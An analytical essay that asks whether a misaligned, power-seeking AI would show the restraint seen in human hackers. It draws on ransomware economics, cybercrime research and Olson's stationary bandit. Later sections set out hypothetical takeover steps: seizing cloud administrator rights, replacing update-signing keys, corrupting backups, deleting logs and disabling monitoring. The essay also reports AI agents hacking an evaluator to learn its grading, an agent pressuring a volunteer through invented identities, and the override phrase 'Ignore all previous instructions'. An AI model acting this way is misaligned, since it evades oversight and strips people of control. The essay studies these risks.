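# Would a power-seeking AI show the restraint of human hackers? A test of the internet security analogy

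## The internet security analogy and the claim that AI allows only one chance

The internet security analogy is an argument about how society can cope with dangerous failures of artificial intelligence (AI). For decades, banks, hospitals and governments have relied on networks full of security flaws. Criminals and foreign intelligence services broke in, the owners repaired what damage they could and fixed the flaws, and the networks stayed in use. People who draw the analogy expect that AI systems will similarly misbehave, that someone will notice, and that repairs will keep up well enough. Their opponents answer that a powerful enough AI could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to repair anything.

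The failures discussed here come from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Alignment is the work of preventing this.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the analogy runs like this:

1. Software has always contained flaws that let outsiders in.
2. Attackers found many of these flaws and used some of them.
3. Defenders mostly reacted afterwards, by writing and installing patches (corrected versions of the faulty code).
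4. Civilization survived, at a cost.
5. AI systems will fail too, and society can handle their failures in the same way, one repair after another.

The first four steps are historical claims, and recent events fit them. Roughly 70% of the world's websites run on PHP, a programming language, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. In October 2026, PHP's developers released urgent fixes for flaws that AI models had found, and government agencies across Europe took their sites offline as a precaution. The flaws were more than a decade old, as Albergotti (2026) points out in *Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems*.

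Patching is an imperfect remedy because a published patch gives attackers the information they need to attack everyone who has not installed it yet, as the economist Paul Krugman explains in *Hack Apocalypse Now*. Many organizations are slow to fix flaws. Bloomberg Opinion cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Flaws will not run out, either. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, gives two reasons: programs never specify perfectly what people want from them, and modern programs depend on other organizations' code, which nobody can inspect as a whole.

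So patching alone cannot explain step 4. Google's threat-intelligence team, whose figures appear in the same Bloomberg editorial, found that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities discovered in the first half of 2026. The essay *Cybersecurity: Let's Play to Win* (2026) says that in the past, attackers used a fraction of the available flaws and "the system staggered along". It argues that this is no longer good enough, because AI models can now break into a large technology company unaided. Most vulnerabilities did little harm because nobody exploited them. People usually state the analogy without explaining why nobody did, but step 5 depends on the reason.

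Step 5 still has plenty of defenders. One is Zack Korman, a security engineer who runs a company that monitors AI agents. In a debate that Shapira published in October 2026 as *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Korman said he expects security failures well short of extinction, and expects people to learn from them and, if need be, to stop. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in *nicholas decker in hell*, prefers an analogy to aviation. He says that engineers just patch little problems without a grand theory of why airplanes crash, and that alignment will be the same.

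Some AI failures already follow the internet's pattern, in which a security hole stays open for a while and is then fixed. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, to the cat-and-mouse games of computer security. From September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override the standing instructions of OpenAI's most advanced models. The hole was fixed after 22 months, but these models could do little harm once someone had tricked them.

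Some of the people who know the history of internet security best do not find it reassuring. *Security Mindset*, by a practitioner who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, draws a warning for alignment from that history: a system has only the security features that someone deliberately designed into it.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of the opposing claim in 2022. He wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI of dangerous intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. One of his examples of a dangerous level is close to ordinary hacking. An AI at that level could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the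 machines it breaks into.

Yudkowsky has in mind a failure that leaves nobody able to repair the damage and start over. In the same passage he wrote that people can gather all sorts of information beforehand from weaker systems whose failures they survive. But once systems pass a certain level of power, people can no longer learn from the worst errors. He thought that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas about alignment work.

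Many readers heard the stronger claim anyway, and Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) He argues that a project can allow only one try as a whole even if most of its parts allow many. The founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe as often as they like but get only one try at the company. He also uses the example of war, citing France's Maginot Line.

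The Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe, is the most relevant example for learning from earlier systems. NASA had flown probes before, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics very well. It lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's earlier experience got the probe nearly to Mars, but no test on the ground had reproduced those eleven months.

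Yudkowsky thinks AI is in a worse position. He argues that any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that could not, and that a weaker AI that reasons well will know which kind it is. Its good behavior is then poor evidence of what a stronger one would do, just as repaying a ten-dollar loan is poor evidence that someone can be trusted with a billion dollars. This is a direct objection to step 5, because internet defenders learned something from each intrusion about how the next intruder might get in, and an AI that waits until it can win gives them no earlier intrusions to study.

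### Replies: many failures are survivable

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try. He rejects the idea that people cannot learn about alignment from the experiments and failures that come before that try, and he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failure and can also study in advance how an AI might alter its outward behavior to look better aligned than it is.

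Christiano's points of agreement are less reassuring for anyone relying on the internet's record. He expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He also sees a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. The first point marks a difference from computer security. A company whose AI sells well and merely looks aligned has much less reason to solve alignment than a hospital has to close a security hole after criminals have locked its records.

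Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that talk of a first critical try plays down trial and error. He argued that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to catch the problem and work on it. In a 2026 comment under *Irretrievability*, he restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so critical tries exist, probably several of them. But he said that probability depends a great deal on what people do with weaker systems first: studying them, making the world harder to attack, and getting useful labor out of them, including alignment research.

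Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is 5% at each of ten successive levels. The chance of getting through all ten is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If preparation cuts the risk at each level to 1%, that chance rises to about 90%. Marks and Yudkowsky can agree on this calculation and still differ hugely about how much preparation reduces the risk. Marks calls the disagreement quantitative, and that seems right. *Irretrievability* shows by analogy that what people learn on safe systems can fail to carry over, but neither it nor Marks's comment measures how much will fail to carry over in the case of AI.

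The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the first point at which AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to kill or disempower everyone else if it tries. Until then, people are safe from takeover because an attempt would fail, but from that point on they are safe only if the AI chooses not to try. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when that point has arrived, and that more such points may follow as developers build stronger systems.

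Carlsmith also gives reasons to find the phrase less alarming. Sipping from a new bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, since the water might contain deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People sometimes get hard things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing after a lot of practice at lower stakes. They might also catch an AI in a failed takeover attempt and learn from it. Carlsmith takes the core of the worry to be a more specific suspicion that low-stakes practice with AI will not be enough like the real thing, for instance because the AIs are working against the tests.

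The advantage need not belong to a single system either. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases:

- One agent could take over alone. He thinks people can prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one AI.
- Several agents could take over by coordinating. This is harder to prevent, because people may well need some powerful AIs to hold others in check.
- Many agents could seize power separately within a short time, each prompted by the same crisis, say, or by seeing another one try.
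- Many agents could seize power separately over a long time.

The last case looks most like the internet's past. If one AI escapes onto servers in one country and starts copying itself, and another does the same elsewhere six months later, people have had time to deal with the first, and repairing the damage afterward is a reasonable plan. That plan is much worse if the second escape comes only a few days after the first.

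Carlsmith observes that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. If so, no lone hacker has ever been able to take over the world and chosen not to, although a great many hackers could have done more damage than they did.

### Three kinds of attacker

"Restraint" here means doing less harm than one could. Attackers may show restraint because they depend on the target, fear retaliation, or have nothing to gain from doing more harm. How much restraint to expect depends on what the attacker wants.

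A parasitic attacker gains only as long as the network and its owners keep functioning. For example, the criminals who attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 used ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the attack caused problems with the company's accounting and billing and disrupted the flow of oil to the East Coast of the United States. Parasitic attackers can do serious damage, but they can't collect a ransom from a company that has gone out of business. Spies are usually parasitic too, because they need their targets to keep writing messages. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, considers espionage a far more pervasive threat than catastrophic cyberwar.

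A destructive attacker gains from the damage itself, or does not care about it, and has no stake in the target's survival. For example, a state at war might try to cause a blackout by putting a wiper, software that permanently destroys data, into the computers of its enemy's power companies.

A takeover-seeking agent aims for lasting control, so that others can no longer stop or correct it. A hypothetical example is an AI that copies itself onto a cloud company's servers, changes the administrators' passwords and disables the controls they would use to shut it down. AI agents have broken into real networks. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*).

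A takeover-seeking AI would have reason to keep networks running, because software needs electricity, chips and working connections. If it had no machines of its own to maintain these, it might look after a network more carefully than any ransomware gang would. But it would still want to shut the owners out. A ransomware gang needs the owners because they pay the ransom. An AI could need the network but not the people who hold the passwords, or need those people only until it could do their work itself.

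Would a misaligned AI lack the restraint that human attackers have shown? People have also survived many intelligent human adversaries, including some who wanted to get rid of their victims. Does that alone refute the claim that AI failures are uniquely unrecoverable?

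## The view that attackers hold back because they live off the network

In the early 1990s, American analysts began to warn of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack over computer networks that would cripple the country. By 2018 nobody had launched one. In *Rethinking Cybersecurity* (2018), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, James Lewis found thousands of cases of crime and espionage, but only a handful of attacks meant to disrupt or destroy, and no deaths. Networks had many vulnerabilities throughout those years, so good defenses can't explain why destructive attacks were so rare. Lewis concluded that the attackers who could have done more damage had reasons not to.

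If he is right, defenders could keep repairing the damage partly because attackers kept it small enough to repair.

### Attackers need the network too

The political scientist Jon Lindsay had offered a more general explanation a year earlier, in *Restrained by design* (Lindsay, 2017). He starts from the fact that many parties built cyberspace together, and that it works because they all keep to common protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. He compares these arrangements to contracts, some in software and some in human habits. Like most contracts, they are incomplete, and hackers exploit the gaps. Nobody who writes an email program can foresee everything that a stranger might send to it, and the market often gives companies too little reason to try.

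Using the network therefore exposes the user. A bank whose customers want to log in from home has to accept connections from people it can't see, and some of them will be thieves. Disconnecting would shut out the thieves, but it would also lose the bank its customers. Lindsay ties the benefits of using the network directly to this vulnerability.

Attackers depend on the network too. A thief who sends a false invoice needs the email to arrive, the victim's computer to open it and a bank to move the money. Breaking the protocols behind these steps would make the theft impossible. Lindsay writes that attackers "must cooperate to compete". He therefore describes hacking as cheating within the rules, closer to the contest between spies and spy-catchers than to war.

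This limits how severe attacks get, because an attack that wrecked the network would end the cheating. Attacks can still vary endlessly, since there is always another trick to try on a system that has to stay open. Lindsay adds that deception gets harder where the political stakes are high, because owners guard those systems better and governments are more willing to punish intruders. He predicted that cheating would become more devious and attacks less damaging.

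Lindsay's argument is much stronger for the network as a whole than for any one victim. A criminal who ruins one hospital can still reach every other hospital, so needing common protocols gives him no reason to spare that one. Some attackers have also released worms and wipers that spared hardly anyone. Explaining why attackers so often do less than they could to a particular company or country also requires looking at their motives in the individual attack.

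### Dependence, fear and lack of gain

A parasitic attacker holds back because it depends on its target. This is Lindsay's idea applied to a single company or machine. The restraint ends once the attacker has what it came for or can get it more easily elsewhere.

Lewis explains the behavior of states mainly by their fear of retaliation. He argues that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea keep their operations below the level that other governments would treat as a use of force. That level is imprecise but usually means destruction or casualties. An enemy might be tempted by a cyberattack that disabled all of America's strategic weapons at once, but it could not count on complete success, and Lewis notes that facing 50 missiles instead of 100 would be little comfort.

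Lewis's best case is Ukraine. Russian hackers interfered with Ukrainian power facilities during a war in which artillery was already killing civilians, so Russia had less reason than usual to hold back. The power went out for a few hours. Lewis reads the outage as a signal of what Russia could do, and thinks a long blackout would have looked like escalation. He also writes that the Russians could "perhaps" have done more. His argument depends heavily on whether they could have, because an attacker who tried and failed to cause a long blackout would have left much the same record.

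Fear of this kind limits the damage but doesn't reduce the number of attacks. Lewis says states have acted with impunity below the threshold. The same fear would not restrain an attacker who expected not to be identified or who thought nobody could retaliate.

Attackers who have nothing to gain from causing damage need no self-control to hold back, and their restraint ends as soon as someone finds a use for the damage. Lewis thinks terrorists have mostly left computer networks alone because cyberattacks produce little of the violence they want. Criminals hack for money, and a blackout offers no obvious way to make any. Lewis also thinks both groups lack the skill, a different explanation that would make their restraint less reassuring.

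### Ransomware as a business

Ransomware gangs are the attackers whose dependence on their victims is easiest to see, because they write about it in their advertisements.

DarkSide, the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, appeared in August 2020. It supplied software and a negotiating service to other criminals, whom it called partners, and shared the ransoms with them. According to Krebs on Security (2021), a site that covers computer crime, DarkSide let partners attack only big companies and banned attacks on healthcare, schools, funeral services, nonprofits and the public sector. DarkSide told prospective partners that its victims paid often and quickly because they knew they would receive working decryption tools.

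In January 2021 the gang DarkSide demanded $30 million from an American company with $15 billion in annual revenue. During the negotiation, it told the company that the company wasn't poor and could easily afford the payment. The company offered $2.25 million. DarkSide came down to $28.7 million and threatened to raise the price to $60 million in eight hours. When the company said it had authority to pay $4.75 million, the gang dropped to $12 million, and they settled at $11 million. The gang promised not to attack the company again or help anyone else do so. DarkSide could have destroyed the company's files out of spite at the first low offer, but then it would have earned nothing.

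Four months later, Colonial shut down about 5,500 miles of pipeline in response to a DarkSide attack. The gang said in a short statement, "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society." It said it would start checking the companies its partners wanted to attack. According to Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021), experts found the statement unusual and took it as a sign that the scheme had gone wrong.

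Criminals pursued by the FBI have good reason to write such a thing, so the statement is weak evidence of what they wanted. DarkSide's rules about targets are better evidence because they predate the pipeline's closure, but they fit more than one motive. A funeral home has little money, and a gang that locks up a hospital invites a more determined police response. Dependence on the network, fear of the police and lack of gain would all lead a gang to spare the same targets, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

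The restraint also had large gaps. Even an attacker who wants the victim to survive can misjudge the consequences, as DarkSide apparently did with the pipeline. Other gangs were less selective about their targets. Ransomware hit almost 2,400 American governments, healthcare facilities and schools in 2020, according to a count by the security firm Emsisoft cited by Krebs on Security. DarkSide had also found a way to profit from harming its victims. If a company refused to pay, the gang offered to tell investors about the stolen data before publishing it, so that they could bet on a fall in the company's share price, and a criminal with such a bet gains more the more the victim is harmed.

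Reputation also protects victims only when they can check what they paid for. Gangs of this kind ask for two payments, one for the key that unlocks the files and one for a promise to delete the stolen copies. Victims learn almost at once whether the key works, but nobody outside the gang can see whether it deleted the copies. When Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted another gang, LockBit, in 2024, it found that the gang had never deleted the data, even for victims who paid, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank in London.

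### Botnets and spies

A botnet is a group of infected machines that one operator controls remotely, often without the owners noticing. The operator might use them to send spam. A machine that crashes can't send spam, and an owner who sees it malfunctioning may remove the infection, so the operator does best with software that leaves the computer working normally.

Each infected machine is worth very little to its operator. Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), reports that infected machines in rich countries sold for roughly $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. At these prices the operator would hardly miss a thousand machines. Operators leave machines intact mainly because wrecking a stranger's laptop would earn them even less than the 10 cents it sells for.

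The operator's interest in keeping infected computers working also doesn't protect anyone those computers attack. A botnet can flood a website with so much traffic that it stops responding, without harming the infected computers.

Spies depend on their targets more heavily, because they want the host machine to keep working and its users to keep trusting it. *A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) counts the SolarWinds operation among the few truly sophisticated intrusions. One group used forged credentials to get access to many thousands of corporate and government sites, and nobody noticed for a long time. If the intruders had broken the systems they were reading, engineers would have investigated and the spying would have ended.

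But spies can also use their access to prepare for an attack. Lewis notes that Russia, Iran and China have searched American infrastructure for weaknesses they could exploit in a conflict. An attacker preparing for this needs a power company's computers to keep working until the conflict starts, and would be as careful not to break anything as a spy who only wanted to collect information.

### Why attackers leave most holes alone

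Attackers' dependence on the network explains some of the care they take with machines they have already entered, but not why they never entered most others. Herley starts from this puzzle. Everybody would get hacked every day if every defender had to block every attack while an attacker needed only one hole, as security experts often say.

He explains this with arithmetic. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, the two billion people then online would have outnumbered them a thousand to one. A criminal who wants money must choose a victim, break in and turn the access into cash. To make a profit, his average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the average cost of all three steps.

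Some attacks, such as fraudulent emails, cost barely more to send to two million people than to one million, but they are highly visible, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. Attacks that need work on each victim avoid this problem, but they require the criminal to know whom to pick. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attempt in 20 must pay off, the criminal needs to find an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is about 14 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it, according to figures Herley cites, and medicine had decades and millions of cases to develop that test.

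Access to an account doesn't guarantee a thief the money either. A thief with a stolen bank password can order a transfer, but the bank will usually reverse it once someone reports the fraud. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who receives the transfer and forwards the money in a way that nobody can reverse. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transactions. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits how much thieves can steal.

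Kapoor and Narayanan also conclude, in their 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and are stopped by the difficulty of making money from access. Collier and Clayton describe a case that fits this view well. In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied the website of a gift-voucher company, bought Google adverts to put his copy at the top of the search results, and took £6,000 in a week. Police later found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. The scheme required little technical skill. The laborious part seems to have been the PayPal accounts, which he needed in large numbers so that no single one would attract attention.

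Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs that AI had changed any of this, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They treat cybercrime as a population of small start-ups that struggle to cash out, manage customers and automate dull administration, and that soon face too many competitors in anything that works. The title names two possible futures: a "stand-alone complex", in which AI agents would do the work of a whole criminal gang, and "vibercrime", in which chatbots would help people write code but leave the business much as it was.

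The researchers found something closer to the second, and even tamer. Criminals used AI mainly for spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud, which already relied on automation. People with few skills got little out of AI coding tools, since ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. The researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to run botnets or cash out. Collier's message to industry was "don't panic yet", as quoted in LBC's *Cybercriminals struggling to adopt AI in their work, research suggests*. But the study quotes forum posts only up to the end of 2025, and it leaves out government hackers and serious organized crime. It is good evidence about ordinary criminals before the AI models of 2026.

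Joshua Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, that attackers pick the easiest way to get what they want. Most of them already manage with stolen passwords, deceptive emails and publicly known flaws, so the difficulty of finding new flaws, which AI reduces, wasn't holding them back. He points out that AI can already write fluent scam messages and imitate voices almost for free, yet the predicted flood of attacks hasn't come. A reader objected that reported losses to internet fraud in the United States rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Those figures show that losses can grow fivefold in five years while attackers keep using easy methods, but they don't show that AI caused the rise, which began before ChatGPT.

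RUSI's commentary supports Saxe on ransomware. It argues that access to victims isn't what limits ransomware gangs, and cites the gang Cl0p, which used a single flaw to steal data from more than a thousand organizations and then apparently had trouble dealing with so many victims at once.

All this makes a good case that attackers leave most holes alone because they have no profitable use for them. This protection has two weaknesses. One is that holes nearly worthless to criminals can become valuable without anyone inventing a new way in, as happened with ransomware. In 2014 Herley mentioned ransomware as a possible way to make money, best suited to victims without good backups, but he thought stolen bank passwords were a better prospect. Within a few years ransomware had become a major criminal industry. RUSI attributes the change to cryptocurrency, which made it easy to collect payment,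 and to the decision to go after organizations instead of individuals. The break-ins used techniques that had been around for nearly a decade.

The other weakness is that attacks can become easier to carry out. Before the 2016 breach of the taxi company Uber, two criminals paid a programmer for a script that tested leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 that worked (Sanabria, 2026, *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*). They ranked the organizations by the popularity of their websites and started with Uber. They had used only one other set of credentials before their arrest, leaving more than 99.99% of the passwords unused. This hardly counts as restraint, because they had a ranked list and ran out of time to work through it. AI agents could supply the labor they lacked.

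There are early signs that AI is changing criminal hacking. *The End of the Artisanal Hack*, published by PYMNTS, reports that in May 2026 Google's researchers described what they believed was the first AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw that criminals planned to use on a mass scale. AI may also help gangs make money from the data they steal. They take whole databases and have seldom had the time or the English to read them. RUSI cites one group, FulcrumSec, that used a language model to search stolen data for material to use against the victim in negotiations. If gangs are limited mainly by how hard it is to make money from an attack, a tool that finds the most embarrassing documents could help them more than another way to break in.

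### A model of the parasitic attacker

A toy model, which is an original illustration and not based on data, shows how much an attacker should take from a victim it wants to keep.

An attacker has access to one host, such as a company. In each period the host has something of value V, and the attacker takes a share h of it, between 0 and 1. The host survives the period with probability 1 − h², so taking more makes collapse more likely. If the host survives, it recovers fully and the attacker can take the same share again. The attacker values later gains less than present ones, multiplying them by a factor d, between 0 and 1, for each period it has to wait.

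Call the total expected value of the access W. It equals this period's take plus the discounted chance of being in the same position next period:

W = hV + d(1 − h²)W

Solving for W gives

W = hV / (1 − d + dh²)

The attacker's best share h satisfies h² = (1 − d)/d when the right-hand side is at most 1. Otherwise, the attacker does best by taking everything.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Best share to take (h) | Total value to the attacker | Periods the host lasts, on average |
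|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 5.03V | 99 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.67V | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.09V | 2.3 |
| 0.5 or less | 1 | V | 1 |

A patient attacker with d = 0.9 takes a third each time and ends up with 1.67V, compared with V for taking everything at once. This restraint requires no kindness or fear. The attacker still kills the host eventually, and the host is expected to last only nine periods.

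The result depends heavily on the term h², which makes small thefts almost harmless because an attacker who takes 10% kills the host only 1% of the time. If the risk is instead proportional to the theft, so that taking 10% kills the host 10% of the time, the total becomes hV/(1 − d + dh). This is largest at h = 1 for any d below 1, so the attacker takes everything, however patient it is. A long horizon therefore isn't sufficient for restraint. The host must also be able to withstand small losses, as a large company can withstand a modest ransom but a small clinic perhaps can't.

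An attacker may also lose the host to a rival gang, the police or a patch. If the chance of such a loss is q in each period, d(1 − q) replaces d in the formula. For an attacker with d = 0.9, restraint is no longer the better strategy once q exceeds about 44%. Faster patching protects many hosts, but in this model it also gives an attacker who is already inside a reason to take everything before losing access.

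### Stationary and roving bandits

The economist Mancur Olson described this choice in a 1993 article on dictatorship and democracy. A roving bandit passes through a village once and takes everything, since the next bandit would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit controls the village and expects to stay, so he takes a regular share as tax, leaves the villagers enough that producing more is worthwhile, and keeps other bandits out. The villagers' property is safer under him, but they have no way to remove him. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed the people in his territory heavily but defeated a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Many of the people he taxed preferred his rule to roving banditry.

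A long-term spy resembles the stationary bandit fairly closely, but ransomware gangs are harder to classify. DarkSide promised never to return to a company that had paid, so to that company it was a roving bandit that negotiated. It behaved more like a stationary bandit toward future victims, because they would pay only if earlier victims had got their files back. But gangs share the pool of future victims, so a gang that cheats keeps the whole ransom while the resulting distrust hurts its competitors as well. Each gang therefore has less reason for restraint than Olson's stationary bandit, who has the village to himself.

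Competition could therefore weaken this restraint. Hughes and colleagues expect that gangs would fight over infected machines, servers and customers if automation let them work faster and at larger scale. RUSI reports that many cybercrime groups have broken up in the past couple of years. A gang that expects to last six months has little reason to protect a reputation that would bring in money two years from now.

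## The view that an AI seeking power would not hold back

Olson's stationary bandit left the villagers enough to live on, but they had no way to get rid of him. People who reject the internet security analogy expect something similar from a misaligned AI that seeks power. It might do very little damage while people could still stop it, and then take control in a way nobody could reverse.

Proponents of this view argue that hackers want money, secrets or an advantage over an enemy, and that most can get it without taking over anything. An AI might have almost any goal, and they claim that a great many goals would give it a reason to seek power.

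### Why very different goals make power useful

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from more power over it. Carlsmith argues that if such a system plans in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend, it should be expected by default to seek power they did not intend it to have. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, because power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals converge on seeking it.

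One of his examples is an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. This could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten the world. The AI becomes much more dangerous if it also breaks into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid. It could do these things without wanting power for its own sake, because more computers and fewer interruptions help it get electricity to town A.

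Carlsmith finds a rudimentary case of power-seeking in an experiment by OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders locked up ramps they didn't need, because the seekers could use them to climb over walls.

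Carlsmith answers the objection that most people don't seek much power by arguing that most can't get much of it easily. Few people would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. How much power an agent seeks depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its character. If he is right, the modest ambitions of past hackers are a poor guide to what a much more capable agent would attempt.

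In *The Problem*, MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, takes the argument further. It argues that an AI pursuing a long-term goal would treat anyone who might switch it off or change its goal as an obstacle, because either action would stop it from pursuing the original goal. People would also be rivals, since they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later. Both accept that power is useful for most goals, so that idea alone can't justify MIRI's number. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce systems that never consider plans for seizing power, although he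 suspects it would be hard to train a system that plans well but consistently overlooks something so useful.

### Which restraints would still apply

Human attackers hold back because they have nothing to gain from more damage, because they fear retaliation, or because they depend on the target.

Of the reasons human hackers hold back, lack of gain would probably restrain an AI least. The criminals Herley describes ignored most machines on the internet because they couldn't turn access into money. An AI seeking computing power wouldn't need to, because it could use a computer directly to run more copies of itself or train a successor. A household laptop would be of little use for running a large model, so an AI might ignore most people's computers just as criminals do. It would have much more reason to break into a data center.

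Fear of retaliation deters governments because they have territory, people and armies that an enemy can attack. Carlsmith points out that an AI might have no such "return address". It could keep copies of itself in many places, and a biological weapon that killed people would not affect it. People could still find it and shut it down, which would give it a reason to be careful, but also a reason to disempower them. A successful takeover would end the threat of shutdown, whereas Russia cannot expect a cyberattack to end the threat of American retaliation for good.

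Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, compares power-seeking AIs to a population on the verge of revolt. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then join together when they see a real chance of winning. Carlsmith makes the related point that AI systems already in use might behave well for a long time because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk, then stop when circumstances change, for instance if other misaligned AIs throw society into disorder.

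Dependence is the restraint most likely to bind an AI, because it can't run without electricity and chips.

### Keeping the machines without keeping their owners

The AI needs the machines to work, but it does not need their current owners to stay in charge. Ransomware gangs and spies have usually needed both, because gangs need someone to pay them and spies need someone to write messages worth reading. An AI that wanted a ministry's servers could lock the officials out and keep using the same chips and electricity.

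Suppose an AI gained administrator rights at the largest cloud companies, replaced the keys the companies use to approve software updates, and corrupted the backups engineers would need to restore the old system. If it left everything else alone, websites would still load and salaries would still arrive on time. Hours of outage and dollars lost, the usual measures of a cyberattack, might be close to zero. Yet if nobody still had the power and means to undo these changes, the failure would be unrecoverable.

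A worm that shut down half the internet for a week would do enormous damage, but people could repair it if they still had clean copies of their software and control over their machines. So the internet's decades of uptime are good evidence that its functions can survive attacks. They are much weaker evidence that people could regain control from an attacker who wanted to keep it, because few attackers have wanted to.

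Dependence could still protect people if the AI gained more from cooperating with them than from disempowering them. Economists have known since David Ricardo that a party that is better at everything can still profit from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this no longer holds once the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. For example, once people had automobiles, they needed fewer horses and turned the surplus into glue. How soon an AI might reach that point depends on how much work it still needs people to do.

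### What an AI could afford to damage

At first, an AI would rely on people for almost everything physical. Technicians replace broken parts in data centers, utilities supply the power, and new chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars each. The AI would therefore need to avoid a long blackout, a war that stopped chip production, or a panic in which governments switched off data centers. It could still delete the logs of its own actions, disable monitoring software or sabotage a rival AI, since none of this would have to interrupt its own power supply and much of it would look like ordinary computer crime. Such attacks could also destroy some of the means of repair, so some of the damage that least threatened the AI would be among the hardest for people to withstand.

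Later, the AI might replace some of these workers with machines and gain influence over others. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI might get people to work for it, and he expects it to control automated factories and laboratories more easily than those that need people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes powerful AI as able to direct people and experiments and order materials over the internet.

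People can refuse to help an AI. According to Siasat's *The AI race is the danger, say the people who built it*, an agent under test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting bad code into a software project, but he refused. However, an AI that needed a thousand helpers could tolerate a very large number of refusals. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property for it, so that its headquarters would legally belong to people and be hard for the authorities to detect. At this stage an AI could cripple a regulator, a competing company or even a hostile government without harming itself, but it still couldn't risk an economic collapse that stopped people from making chips or running power stations.

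A self-sufficient AI would have robots that could mine materials, generate electricity, make chips and build more robots. It could damage anything except its own equipment. MIRI thinks people might die at this stage even if the AI no longer saw them as a threat, because rapidly expanding industry could produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

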